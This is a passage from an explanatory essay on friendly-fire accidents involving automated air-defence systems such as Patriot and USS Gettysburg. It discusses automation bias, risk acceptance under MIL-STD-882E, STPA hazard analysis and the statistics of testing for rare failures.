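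Eleven days later, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the sequence from Central Command's summary. A Patriot battery identified one of the jets as a missile and told its headquarters, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front detected the jet, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The operators became "increasingly confident" as the reports agreed, and the headquarters ordered two missiles fired. Central Command did not explain in the summary how anyone had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile.

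The three crews' agreement was weak evidence because they were all using Patriot equipment, and the first battery's report had influenced the headquarters' judgement before the second battery reported.

According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the test findings did not reach operator training. The Army had assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but nobody had tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the coded identification signal had also performed poorly in many training exercises. The panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

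US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in that war, nine against missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,500 sorties. That rate is more useful to a pilot estimating the risk of a flight, but an operator looking at a recommendation to fire needs the 18% figure, which should have made anyone hesitate. The Defense Science Board counted about 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, four times the ratio at the example base. The board nevertheless judged the missile defence a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened their assigned areas and none of the missiles did any damage.

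### Lohatla, 2007

In October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun went out of control during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla in South Africa and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports suggested a computer fault, while the military inquiry pointed to a mechanical failure, and the cause remains disputed. If a part broke, the remedy is inspection and physical stops that keep the barrels from swinging towards people. If the software sent a wrong command, the stops would still help, but inspection of the gun would not find the fault.

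The accident is better evidence about human supervision than about classification, because nobody has suggested that the gun mistook the soldiers for aircraft. A gun of this type fires about 18 rounds a second from its two barrels, so if an operator needs two seconds to notice the problem and reach a switch, the gun will already have fired about 36 rounds.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea, fired missiles at two of the carrier's F/A-18s in the early hours of 22 December 2024. One missile destroyed its target after the crew had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025.

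The strike group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the ship's crew expected. Some of the returning jets received new orders to defend the ships. Marine Corps Times reports that Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. Gettysburg's watch team came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was faulty.

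The Washington Times (2025) reports that after the watch changed, the new operators did not know the ship's identification system was malfunctioning, and the returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. Investigators nevertheless found "multiple data points" from which the operators should have known the aircraft were friendly. The team concluded that the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles, and the captain decided to fire.

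People elsewhere noticed the error almost at once. The strike group's lawyer saw friendly markings on what the ship had called a missile, and a voice on the radio asked the ship to stop shooting. The officer responsible for the battle watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, so an order that late could not have saved either jet.

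Investigators held the captain responsible, finding his decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" for the captain and too little cohesion in the group, but does not mention equipment. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that no mechanical failures contributed. This is hard to reconcile with the investigation's description of repeated identification and data-link failures, or with the $55 million the Navy has since spent correcting deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system. A Navy officer told reporters that the identification problem affected ships "across the board".

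The crews had also had little preparation. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. In a longer exercise, the crews might have learned how their systems behaved together and how to tell when the identification system had stopped working.

### What the equipment did and what people did

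The inquiries show that equipment faults and human decisions both contributed to these accidents, so they cannot be simply divided into machine error and human error. In the two Patriot shootdowns, people acted on a false label from the software. On Gettysburg, the equipment failed to supply a correct label, and people relied on what they expected instead.

| Accident | Part played by the equipment | Part played by people | Could a veto have helped? |
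|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Searched the wrong part of the sky | Ran the battery for 100 hours; issued a vague warning | No, because there was no shot to stop |
| Tornado, 2003 | Labelled a descending jet as a missile | Wrote broad criteria; fired without the wider air picture | Yes, if the crew had waited |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Labelled a jet as a ballistic missile | Treated related reports as independent; ordered the launch | Yes, but everyone who could object agreed |
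| Lohatla, 2007 | Fired out of control, for disputed reasons | Disputed | Only after the first rounds |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Lost identification and data-link information | Assumed friendly jets had landed; chose to fire | Yes, from someone other than the captain |

Misidentification also happens without automation. The US Air Force lost three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, reportedly to a piloted fighter. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Human control of the decision did not prevent that accident, because the crew misjudged what the aircraft was doing even though their screens showed more accurate information.

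### Why supervisors miss errors

One reason is loss of vigilance, which means that people get worse at noticing rare signals the longer they watch for them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force found that radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell noticeably within the first half hour of a two-hour session. At the example base, a false declaration occurs about once every 36 days.

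Another is automation bias, which Hawley defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or to follow a recommendation that other evidence contradicts, as when they approve a false declaration.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how well people catch an automated aid's errors. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with an aid that was usually right. The researchers told them that the gauges were always accurate but the aid was not. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those working without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

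In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. They found the effect in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, participants flew a simulator while checking an automated engine monitor. Participants caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. The problem largely disappeared when checking the monitor was their only task.

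Knowing something about AI does not reliably protect people from over-relying on it. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more experience tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short familiarisation course could therefore make operators more trusting of AI advice.

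None of these participants was a trained air defender under attack. Real stakes might make operators more careful, or fear and time pressure might make them rely more on the machine. The experiments show that the bias exists and can be large, but they cannot show how often the operators of a particular battery would catch the machine's errors.

Patriot crews had also learned the bias from their Army instructors. The general who commissioned Hawley's work was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation", and the Army's own inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills". According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had become less skilled at following other air traffic because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Hawley therefore warns against blaming the operators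 too much. Designers had automated most of the work and left the crew to handle whatever remained, without establishing what that was or whether people could do it.

### What a supervisor adds at the example base

The software at the example base makes about ten false declarations a year. If the supervisor catches 90% of them, about one unintended engagement a year gets through, or 20 over the battery's 20-year service life. To reduce the expected number to one in 20 years, the supervisor would have to catch 99.5%.

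A catch rate means little on its own, because a supervisor who vetoes everything catches 100% of false declarations and lets every drone through. The rate of wrong vetoes matters as well:

unintended engagements = false declarations × (1 − share caught)

drones let through by veto = correct declarations × share wrongly vetoed

Over 20 years, the software makes about 200 false declarations and 198 correct ones. The next table applies the formulas to four supervisors. The 35% in the second row is the share of wrong instructions that students resisted in a study by Skitka and colleagues, and the other percentages are invented.

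| Supervisor | False declarations caught | Correct declarations vetoed | Unintended engagements, 20 years | Drones let through by veto, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 200 | 0 |
| As trusting as the students | 35% | 2% | 130 | 4 |
| Good | 90% | 5% | 20 | 10 |
| Very cautious | 99.5% | 30% | 1 | 59 |

The good supervisor prevents 180 unintended engagements but lets ten drones through, which most commanders would accept. The very cautious one prevents 19 more engagements but lets through another 49 drones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the drones carry and who is in the other aircraft.

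Better software may help less than expected, because it can make the supervisor less likely to catch errors. Suppose engineers cut false declarations from ten a year to 1.1, so that nine in ten declarations are correct. If the supervisor still catches 90% of the false ones, 0.11 unintended engagements a year remain. But a supervisor has good reason to trust software that is usually right. If the catch rate then falls to 35%, 0.7 a year remain, and a ninefold reduction in false declarations has reduced unintended engagements by less than a third. The fall to 35% is an assumption, though the 1993 experiment suggests that steady reliability can produce a large drop.

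An average also doesn't show when operators catch false declarations. They may stop nearly all of them on quiet days and almost none during a raid, when they have only seconds for each track. Friendly aircraft are most likely to be returning in a hurry during raids, as they were in the Red Sea.

### The case for keeping the supervisor

The accident record is biased against supervisors. When an operator overrules a false declaration, there is no accident for a board of inquiry to investigate. Inquiries therefore cover only the times when supervision failed, and nobody can calculate from them what share of false declarations operators catch.

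Supervisors can also use information that the software does not have. An operator can telephone the control tower, hear a pilot on the radio, or remember that a crop-sprayer works the next field every Tuesday. The British board thought that the crew who shot down the Tornado would have been more likely to recognise it as friendly if they had seen the wider air picture. If so, the accident supports equipping supervisors better. The Defense Science Board drew a similar conclusion. It accepted that a largely automatic mode would be needed in a heavy missile attack, but found it poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft and recommended more operator involvement and control.

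The Army acted on part of this advice by trying out a new fire coordination centre to take over firing decisions from two people in a van. The centre was modelled on the combat information centres of Navy ships. A larger team has more sources of information and more people to object, but this helps only if its members know different things and are willing to speak up. Gettysburg had a combat information centre, and its team did not correct the captain.

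Relying on an untested supervisor is dangerous. The belief that operators would compensate for Patriot's classification errors made those errors look tolerable, which weakened the case for fixing them. A supervisor who catches 90% of false declarations is valuable, but if designers merely assume that rate and accept worse software as a result, the battery can be less safe than one whose designers expected no help from the crew. Designers also cannot multiply the risk reduction from supervision by that from automatic limits unless the two fail for different reasons.

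### What it would take to claim 90%

Testers would need to present operators with false declarations that the real software makes, because errors invented for a test may be easier to spot. The operators should be ordinary crews with ordinary training, tested at all hours of a normal watch while carrying out their usual other duties. Some trials should include a raid, a failed transponder, a broken data link and a change of watch just before the critical moment. Testers would have to record wrong vetoes as well as correct ones, and time each decision, since a correct veto is useless after the interceptor has arrived.

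The rarity of errors is the hardest condition to reproduce in a test. A base that produces ten false declarations a year would take ten years to produce 100. A simulator can produce 100 in a week, but operators who expect an error every few minutes will be unusually alert, so the test will probably overstate how well they detect errors. Some airport X-ray machines keep test items rare by inserting images of fictitious weapons among real bags during ordinary shifts, to measure whether screeners notice them. An air-defence unit could add artificial tracks to a normal watch in the same way, provided that the launchers were physically unable to fire.

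Army testing fell well short of this standard. Hawley found that early human-factors assessments of Patriot concentrated on controls, displays and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews. These methods can show that a screen is legible and that operators like it, but not whether operators notice a false label, and crews new to a system often do not know what they are missing. The Army's test procedures also classed soldiers' performance under "supportability" rather than system performance, so a battery could pass on its hardware and software while its crew made the wrong decisions.

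In 2006 the Army tested a new version of Patriot's software, written largely to correct the problems of 2003. Hawley's team watched the test unit complete its scheduled training without reaching the required standard of performance. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that the new version required more of operators than the current training standard prepared them for. The request to release the software to units omitted most of these findings.

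## Finding the hazards and setting a tolerable risk

Hawley's complaint about the 2006 Patriot test implies that some lower frequency of simulated shootdowns would have been acceptable. Before engineers can set that frequency, they have to know which conditions could lead to a shootdown, and someone needs the authority to accept the remaining risk. American weapons programmes follow the Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), for this.

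The standard dates from May 2012. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists an amended version of September 2023 as the latest. A replacement has been slow to arrive. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that a search of 31 civilian standards found one serious candidate. The working group rejected it, partly because it had no compulsory risk matrix and said too little about who may accept a risk. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing, that the group had found 62 gaps in the existing standard. A new edition still needed a recommendation and approval.

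The 2023 amendment defined civilian harm and added reducing that harm to the requirements a programme must look for. The plan behind it called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch. Hales lists no change to the tables used to rate risks.

### From a hazard to a signature

A programme begins by listing hazards. Engineers examine the hardware, software, users and operating environment, along with accidents involving similar systems. They enter each hazard in a tracking system shared by the contractor and the government, then rate how severe the resulting accident could be and how probable it is.

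Catastrophic severity covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. Marginal and Negligible cover less serious injuries and smaller losses. Shooting down any crewed aircraft is therefore rated Catastrophic, whether it is a crop-sprayer with one person aboard or an airliner with 200.

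Severity and probability together give the risk level. The numbers in this table come from an optional appendix; the compulsory part of the standard describes each probability in words.

| Probability | Optional numbers | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.1 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 0.01 to 0.1 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
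| Occasional | 0.001 to 0.01 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 0.000001 to 0.001 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 0.000001 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The programme then reduces the risk, and the standard ranks the measures by how well they work. The best measure is a design that removes the hazard. If the interceptors at the example base could not climb above 1,000 m, they could not reach an airliner at cruising height, though they would still endanger aircraft taking off and landing. If engineers cannot remove a hazard, they should change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe, for instance by adding a different kind of sensor. Engineered features that interrupt the accident come next, such as a lock that prevents firing into the landing corridor. Warning devices rank below these, such as an alarm that sounds when the equipment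 that queries transponders stops working.

Procedures and training are the weakest measures and come last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone when an accident could kill. The Army relied heavily on them when it assumed that Patriot operators would make up for the software's classification errors.

Once engineers have checked that the measures work, an official must accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. Under long-standing acquisition rules, a programme manager may accept Low or Medium risks, an executive in charge of several programmes may accept Serious risks, and the service's head of acquisition may accept High risks. For Serious and High risks, a user representative of equal rank must also agree. Before a test, this representative comes from the command responsible for the people and equipment at risk, while before fielding they represent the units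 that will use the weapon. The procedure does not include a representative for passengers on passing aircraft, who may also be at risk.

### How much scrutiny the software gets

Engineers can use the records of similar motors to estimate how often a motor will fail. The standard does not allow this for software, because each program is largely unique and its failure rate "cannot be based on historical data". The amount of checking depends instead on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. This table applies the standard's five categories to examples from the base in which an error could kill.

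| Software control category | What the software does | Example at the base | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts with no planned way for anything to detect an error and step in | Automatic fire at a missile that leaves 0 seconds for a decision | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard; or displays information that needs immediate action | Automatic fire at a single drone, with 30 seconds for a veto | The same as for category 1 |
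| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Needs a person or another system to complete the command, with independent safeguards for every hazard | Fire only after an operator approves, with those safeguards in place | The same, without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to prevent an accident | A summary of the week's air traffic | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
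| 5. No safety impact | Has no part in anything dangerous | Canteen accounts | None |

These names do not match the classes in Directive 3000.09. The directive classes a battery that fires unless an operator objects as an autonomous weapon, while the standard may class its firing software as "semi-autonomous". The difference does not matter in practice when an error could kill, because the standard then requires the same work for autonomous and semi-autonomous software.

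The category a programme assigns to software that only recommends firing matters more, because nobody has to analyse the code if it qualifies for category 3. An operator who presses a button completes the command, but category 3 also requires redundant safeguards that can act within the time available. That claim would be hard to defend with ten drones arriving and 3 seconds for each. A programme can also skip the work altogether, but for category 1 or 2 software that could kill, it must then record a High risk, and the programme manager either pays for the work or seeks approval to accept the risk.

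MIL-STD-882E counts data as part of software, which would include the numerical weights of a trained network, but analysing code reveals little about a learned component. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents work by the Army's aviation and missile safety office to adapt its methods. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) identifies a more general gap in the standard, which says little about what specific measures suit each level of risk.

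An optional appendix suggests rating a software defect by the number of independent barriers left between it and a deadly accident. The risk is High with no barriers left, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. A false declaration at the example base would rate as Serious if the supervisor were the only barrier. The count is crude because it treats a supervisor who catches 35% of false declarations the same as one who catches 99.5%.

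### Unsafe commands instead of broken parts

A matrix can rate only the hazards that somebody has listed. Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards by asking how each part could fail, but this would have missed the overly broad specification behind the Tornado accident. Engineers using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, look for commands that would be unsafe, whether or not anything has broken. The *STPA Primer* explains that the method was meant to cover accidents caused by parts interacting badly as well as those caused by a part failing.

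Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out the method in their *STPA Handbook*. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with commands going down and feedback coming back up. They then work out when each command would be unsafe, and finally look for the circumstances that could lead to those unsafe commands.

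At the example base, the losses would include deaths in friendly aircraft and deaths on the base from a drone that got through. MIL-STD-882E fits the deaths on the base less well, because it defines an accident as an event that causes *unintentional* harm, and an enemy attack is deliberate. The standard therefore covers missed engagements mainly through its condition that safety work must respect the weapon's "operational effectiveness".

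In the diagram, the commander gives the software its rules for firing, the software sends "engage" to the launcher, and the operator can send a veto. Feedback comes from the radar, the transponder replies and the control tower. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) examines each command under four headings: not providing it, providing it, getting its timing or order wrong, and stopping it too soon or applying it too long. This table works through "engage", with timing and duration each split in two.

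| How "engage" becomes unsafe | Example at the base | Possible cause | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The software orders fire at a light aircraft making an emergency landing | Its radio is dead and its path fits the rule for hostile drones | No automatic fire at an unidentified aircraft on a landing path until the tower has answered |
| Withheld when needed | A drone approaches and no order follows | It crossed a crop-sprayer's path and took over the harmless label | A track loses its label when its movement stops fitting |
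| Given too early | The order goes out 5 seconds after detection | The software acts on a provisional label, before the 10 seconds of classification are over | No order until classification and the transponder query are complete |
| Given too late | The order goes out after 40 seconds, with the drone less than 1 km away | The operator is still dealing with other drones | An alarm before the last useful moment to fire |
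| Stopped too soon | The interceptor loses guidance in flight | The radar turns to another drone | Guidance continues until a hit, a miss or a deliberate abort |
| Applied too long | The order stands after the track's label changes to friendly | The change never reaches the launcher | A change of label cancels the order and aborts the interceptor |

The 40 seconds are the drone's 60-second approach minus the interceptor's 20-second flight. Each requirement is specific enough to test, and together they can conflict. Waiting for the tower protects the light aircraft, but if the tower takes more than 30 seconds to answer, a real drone on the same path will get through. With STPA, designers find such conflicts while there is still time to give the tower a direct line to the battery.

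The analysts repeat the exercise for every other command, including the order to cease fire, which was unsafe on USS Gettysburg because it came too late. The diagram should also include the people who give orders. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* includes the higher levels of command in its explanation of a friendly-fire accident.

The Department of Defense's test guidebook describes a trial of STPA on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the compulsory airworthiness and safety reviews, but a team of experts applied STPA before the flight tests and found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. One issue was that the handover between the software and the human pilot was sometimes ambiguous. The result is encouraging, but any second review by experts might have found something, and nobody compared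 STPA with a different method. The guidebook also warns that the quality of the results depends on the analysts' skill, and that STPA does not produce a probability or a severity. A programme therefore still needs other evidence to rate the hazards that STPA identifies.

### A target for the example base

Suppose the authorities will tolerate one unintended engagement at the base in ten years. The radar opens 99,900 harmless or friendly tracks in that time, so the battery may fire at about one in 100,000 of them. (Demonstrating such a low rate by trials alone would take hundreds of thousands of tracks.)

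The software makes about 100 false declarations in ten years, against a target of one, so other barriers must stop 99 of them. A supervisor who catches 90% leaves ten, and a further barrier must stop nine of those, even though they are the ones the supervisor also got wrong.

The target still allows two unintended engagements over the battery's 20-year life. If they happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none in 20 years is e^−2, or about 14%. Fifty such bases would have an average of five a year in total.

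Each of these events would probably kill someone, so MIL-STD-882E would class them as catastrophic. Their probability level depends on the unit of exposure. Aviation regulators set this unit as the flight hour, but MIL-STD-882E lets each programme choose its own, as long as it records the choice.

| Unit of exposure | Expected unintended engagements at the target | Level by the optional numbers | Risk |
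|---|---|---|---|
| One harmless track | 0.00001 | Remote | Serious |
| One year | 0.1 | Frequent | High |
| 20-year service life | 2 | Frequent | High |

A programme could thus turn a High risk into a Serious one, and have it approved by a lower-ranking official, without changing the weapon. Service life is easier to defend as the unit because the compulsory wording refers to the life of an item. Two events in that life fall between Occasional ("likely to occur sometime") and Probable ("will occur several times"), and either category gives a High risk.

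For the risk to fall to Serious, the base would have to expect fewer than 0.001 unintended engagements over the whole 20-year service life, or fewer than one in 20,000 years. That is 2,000 times stricter than the target. A battery that meets its target would therefore still carry a High risk, which the service's head of acquisition would have to accept personally, with the users' agreement.

### When a missed engagement also kills

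A stricter target looks safer only to someone who ignores the drones. To compare both errors, planners can add up the deaths they expect from each:

expected deaths = (unintended engagements × deaths in each) + (missed engagements × deaths in each)

The next table assumes that each missed drone kills one person on average and that every interceptor hits what it is fired at. It includes the supervisors from the earlier calculation and adds the two drones that the software fails to recognise in 20 years. It also shows two alternatives: locking the launchers permanently, and giving the good supervisor an automatic limit that blocks nine in ten of the remaining wrong shots and no correct ones.

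| Arrangement, over 20 years | Unintended engagements | Missed engagements | Deaths if each unintended engagement kills 2 | Deaths if each kills 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers locked | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| No supervisor | 200 | 2 | 402 | 1,002 |
| Good supervisor | 20 | 12 | 52 | 112 |
| Very cautious supervisor | 1 | 61 | 63 | 66 |
| Good supervisor and automatic limit | 2 | 12 | 16 | 22 |

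Replacing the good supervisor with the very cautious one saves lives only if an unintended engagement kills, on average, more than about 2.6 times as many people as a missed drone (49 more missed drones / 19 fewer unintended engagements). Rare disasters can raise the average deaths per unintended engagement enough to make the very cautious supervisor the better choice. For example, if most of the aircraft hit carry two people but one in 50 is an airliner with 150 aboard, the average rises from two deaths to about five.

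The good supervisor alone misses the target by a factor of ten. Meeting it through caution alone would lead to more deaths if each unintended engagement killed two people. With the automatic limit, the base meets its target and has the fewest deaths in both columns. The strongest justification for a strict target is therefore that engineers can meet it without giving up many correct shots. If they cannot, the authorities have to justify the additional deaths on the base.

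The answer also changes with the threat. In a war where 1,000 of the year's 10,000 tracks are hostile, the very cautious supervisor would prevent less than one unintended engagement a year and let through about 250 more drones. An unintended engagement would then have to kill roughly 290 times as many people as a missed drone to justify the extra caution. A target worked out for a quiet base would not apply in that war, so the threat level it assumes needs to be stated alongside it.

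These totals don't show who is likely to die. Unintended engagements endanger airline passengers, private pilots, friendly aircrew and people on the ground where wreckage falls. Most of them gain nothing from the battery and never agreed to the risk. Missed engagements mainly endanger people at the base, many of whom serve there knowing it may be attacked, though a stray drone can also hit the town next door. Commanders answer for both groups, but they know the people on the base. The Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* quotes a Pentagon instruction that gives commanders "a great responsibility" to reduce the risk to civilians.

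Many people would object that these deaths should not go into the same sum. If a battery shoots down an air ambulance, its own side has killed people who had a right not to be attacked, whereas the enemy does the killing when a drone gets through. The law of war reflects part of this difference, since it forbids directing attacks at civilians and requires feasible precautions to verify a target. A simple total would also justify shooting down any number of airliners if enough soldiers were at risk.

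Every setting of the battery except "locked" carries some chance of killing bystanders, but locking it leaves 200 drones unopposed, and commanders also have a duty to protect the people on the base. Whoever sets the software's threshold therefore trades one harm against the other, even if nobody writes down how the two are weighted. Setting the threshold imposes a small risk on many people, as flying aircraft over houses does, and does not amount to choosing a particular airliner to destroy.

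This reply shows that planners must weigh the two harms, but not that they should weigh them equally. For example, they could count each death among uninvolved people as three. An unintended engagement that kills two would then weigh as much as six deaths on the base, well above the break-even figure of 2.6, and the very cautious supervisor would be preferable to the good one. Alternatively, planners could set a fixed limit on unintended engagements and prevent as many missed engagements as possible within it. This answers more of the objection, because the limit does not rise automatically with the number of soldiers at risk. However, some people on the base may die who would have lived under a looser rule.

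The pressure to loosen the limit will be greatest just before a battle. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of an autonomous system that commanders want for an imminent operation. The system has behaved in unintended ways several times and has not been tested in some of the expected conditions, but using it at once might save lives. The guidebook leaves open whether they may use it. At the example base, the authorities could at least decide in peacetime who may loosen the limit during a heavy attack and by how much, so that an operator with 3 seconds for each drone does not have to make that decision.

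## How many trials it takes to show that failure is rare

The battery at the example base may fire at no more than one in 100,000 harmless or friendly tracks. Before it enters service, testers need evidence that it meets this limit, and the obvious method is to run trials and count the failures. With a limit this low, the count will usually be zero, and the strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials.

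### The zero-failure rule

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, it passes one trial with probability 1 − p and n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. An interceptor that fails 5% of the time would pass 59 trials in a row with probability 0.95^59, or just under 5%. After 59 passes, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the interceptor works at least 95% of the time, because a worse one would very probably have failed by then. For any other confidence C, they set (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and solve for the number of trials:

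n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

If p is the highest acceptable probability of failure per trial, and p is small, then showing at 95% confidence that a system meets this limit takes roughly 3 / p trials without a failure. A system worse than the limit would fail at least once in that many trials at least 95% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this particular system meets the limit, which also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

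| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials without a failure | What the trials require |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor fails at most 1 time in 20 | 59 | About $250 million at the price of the newest Patriot missiles |
| Interceptor fails at most 1 time in 100 | 299 | About $1.3 billion at the same price |
| At most 1 harmless track in 1,000 goes wrong | 2,995 | Four months of the base's traffic |
| At most 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 30 years of traffic |
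| At most 1 in 200 million | About 600 million | 60,000 years of traffic |

Live firings can support the first claim, and cheaper interceptors would allow them to support the second. The fourth row is the base's target. The last row corresponds to a 1 in 1,000 chance of any unintended engagement in the battery's 20-year life. At that level, the risk rating would fall from High to Serious under MIL-STD-882E's optional numbers.

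These figures are minimums because they assume no failures. Testers who want to allow for one failure must plan 93 firings instead of 59, or about 474,000 tracks instead of 300,000. A good battery can also fail the test through bad luck. One that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 tracks without an unintended engagement, and one that is five times better has a 55% chance.

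### Driverless cars and flight software

Developers of driverless cars have the same problem. Road accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles by 2015. Showing that a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars, if a fleet that really was that much safer is to have an 80% chance of passing the test.

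More common events are easier to measure. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show a rate no higher than that of human drivers. The example base could likewise measure its false declarations within months, although it would still have to work out how many of them lead to shots. Testers can also accept a lower confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes use 50% for components. That would cut the base's test from 30 years to seven, but a battery with a failure rate just over the limit would then pass half the time.

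*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's model and others like it for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula above. It has only a limited effect on the figure of 11 billion miles, because the fleet would have about 100 fatal failures over that distance.

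The requirements for flight software are much stricter. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system that is allowed to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this limit would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing, so the first failure would take about 1.1 million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

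Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They argued that people with no prior opinion of a program, after it has run for some time without failure, should give it an even chance of running that long again without failure. Ten years without an unintended engagement at the base would therefore justify only even odds of another ten without one.

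All three studies assume a constant failure rate and independent trials. The flight-software figures also depend on how often the program receives new data, which for flight controls is ten or more times a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same standard, if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. Air defence at a quiet base, with 27 tracks a day, is closer to this case. If a computer could replay a recorded track every tenth of a second, it would get through 300,000 in about eight hours and 600 million in about two years.

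Such replays test only the software, because the supervisor cannot work at that speed. Someone also has to know the correct label for every track, and Butler and Finelli warned that judging the answers often takes longer than producing them. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and accepted that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible. They wrote that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the means of judging the answers can be trusted. They also rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing its owners can pay for.

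### Testing each barrier separately

The base's target looks much easier to demonstrate if testers divide it among several barriers. In the earlier calculation, the base met its target with software that mislabels one harmless track in 1,000, and a supervisor and an automatic limit that each stop nine in ten of the errors that reach them. Testers could support these claims with 2,995 tracks for the software and 29 wrong declarations for each of the other two barriers, provided there were no failures. This testing would take months instead of 30 years.

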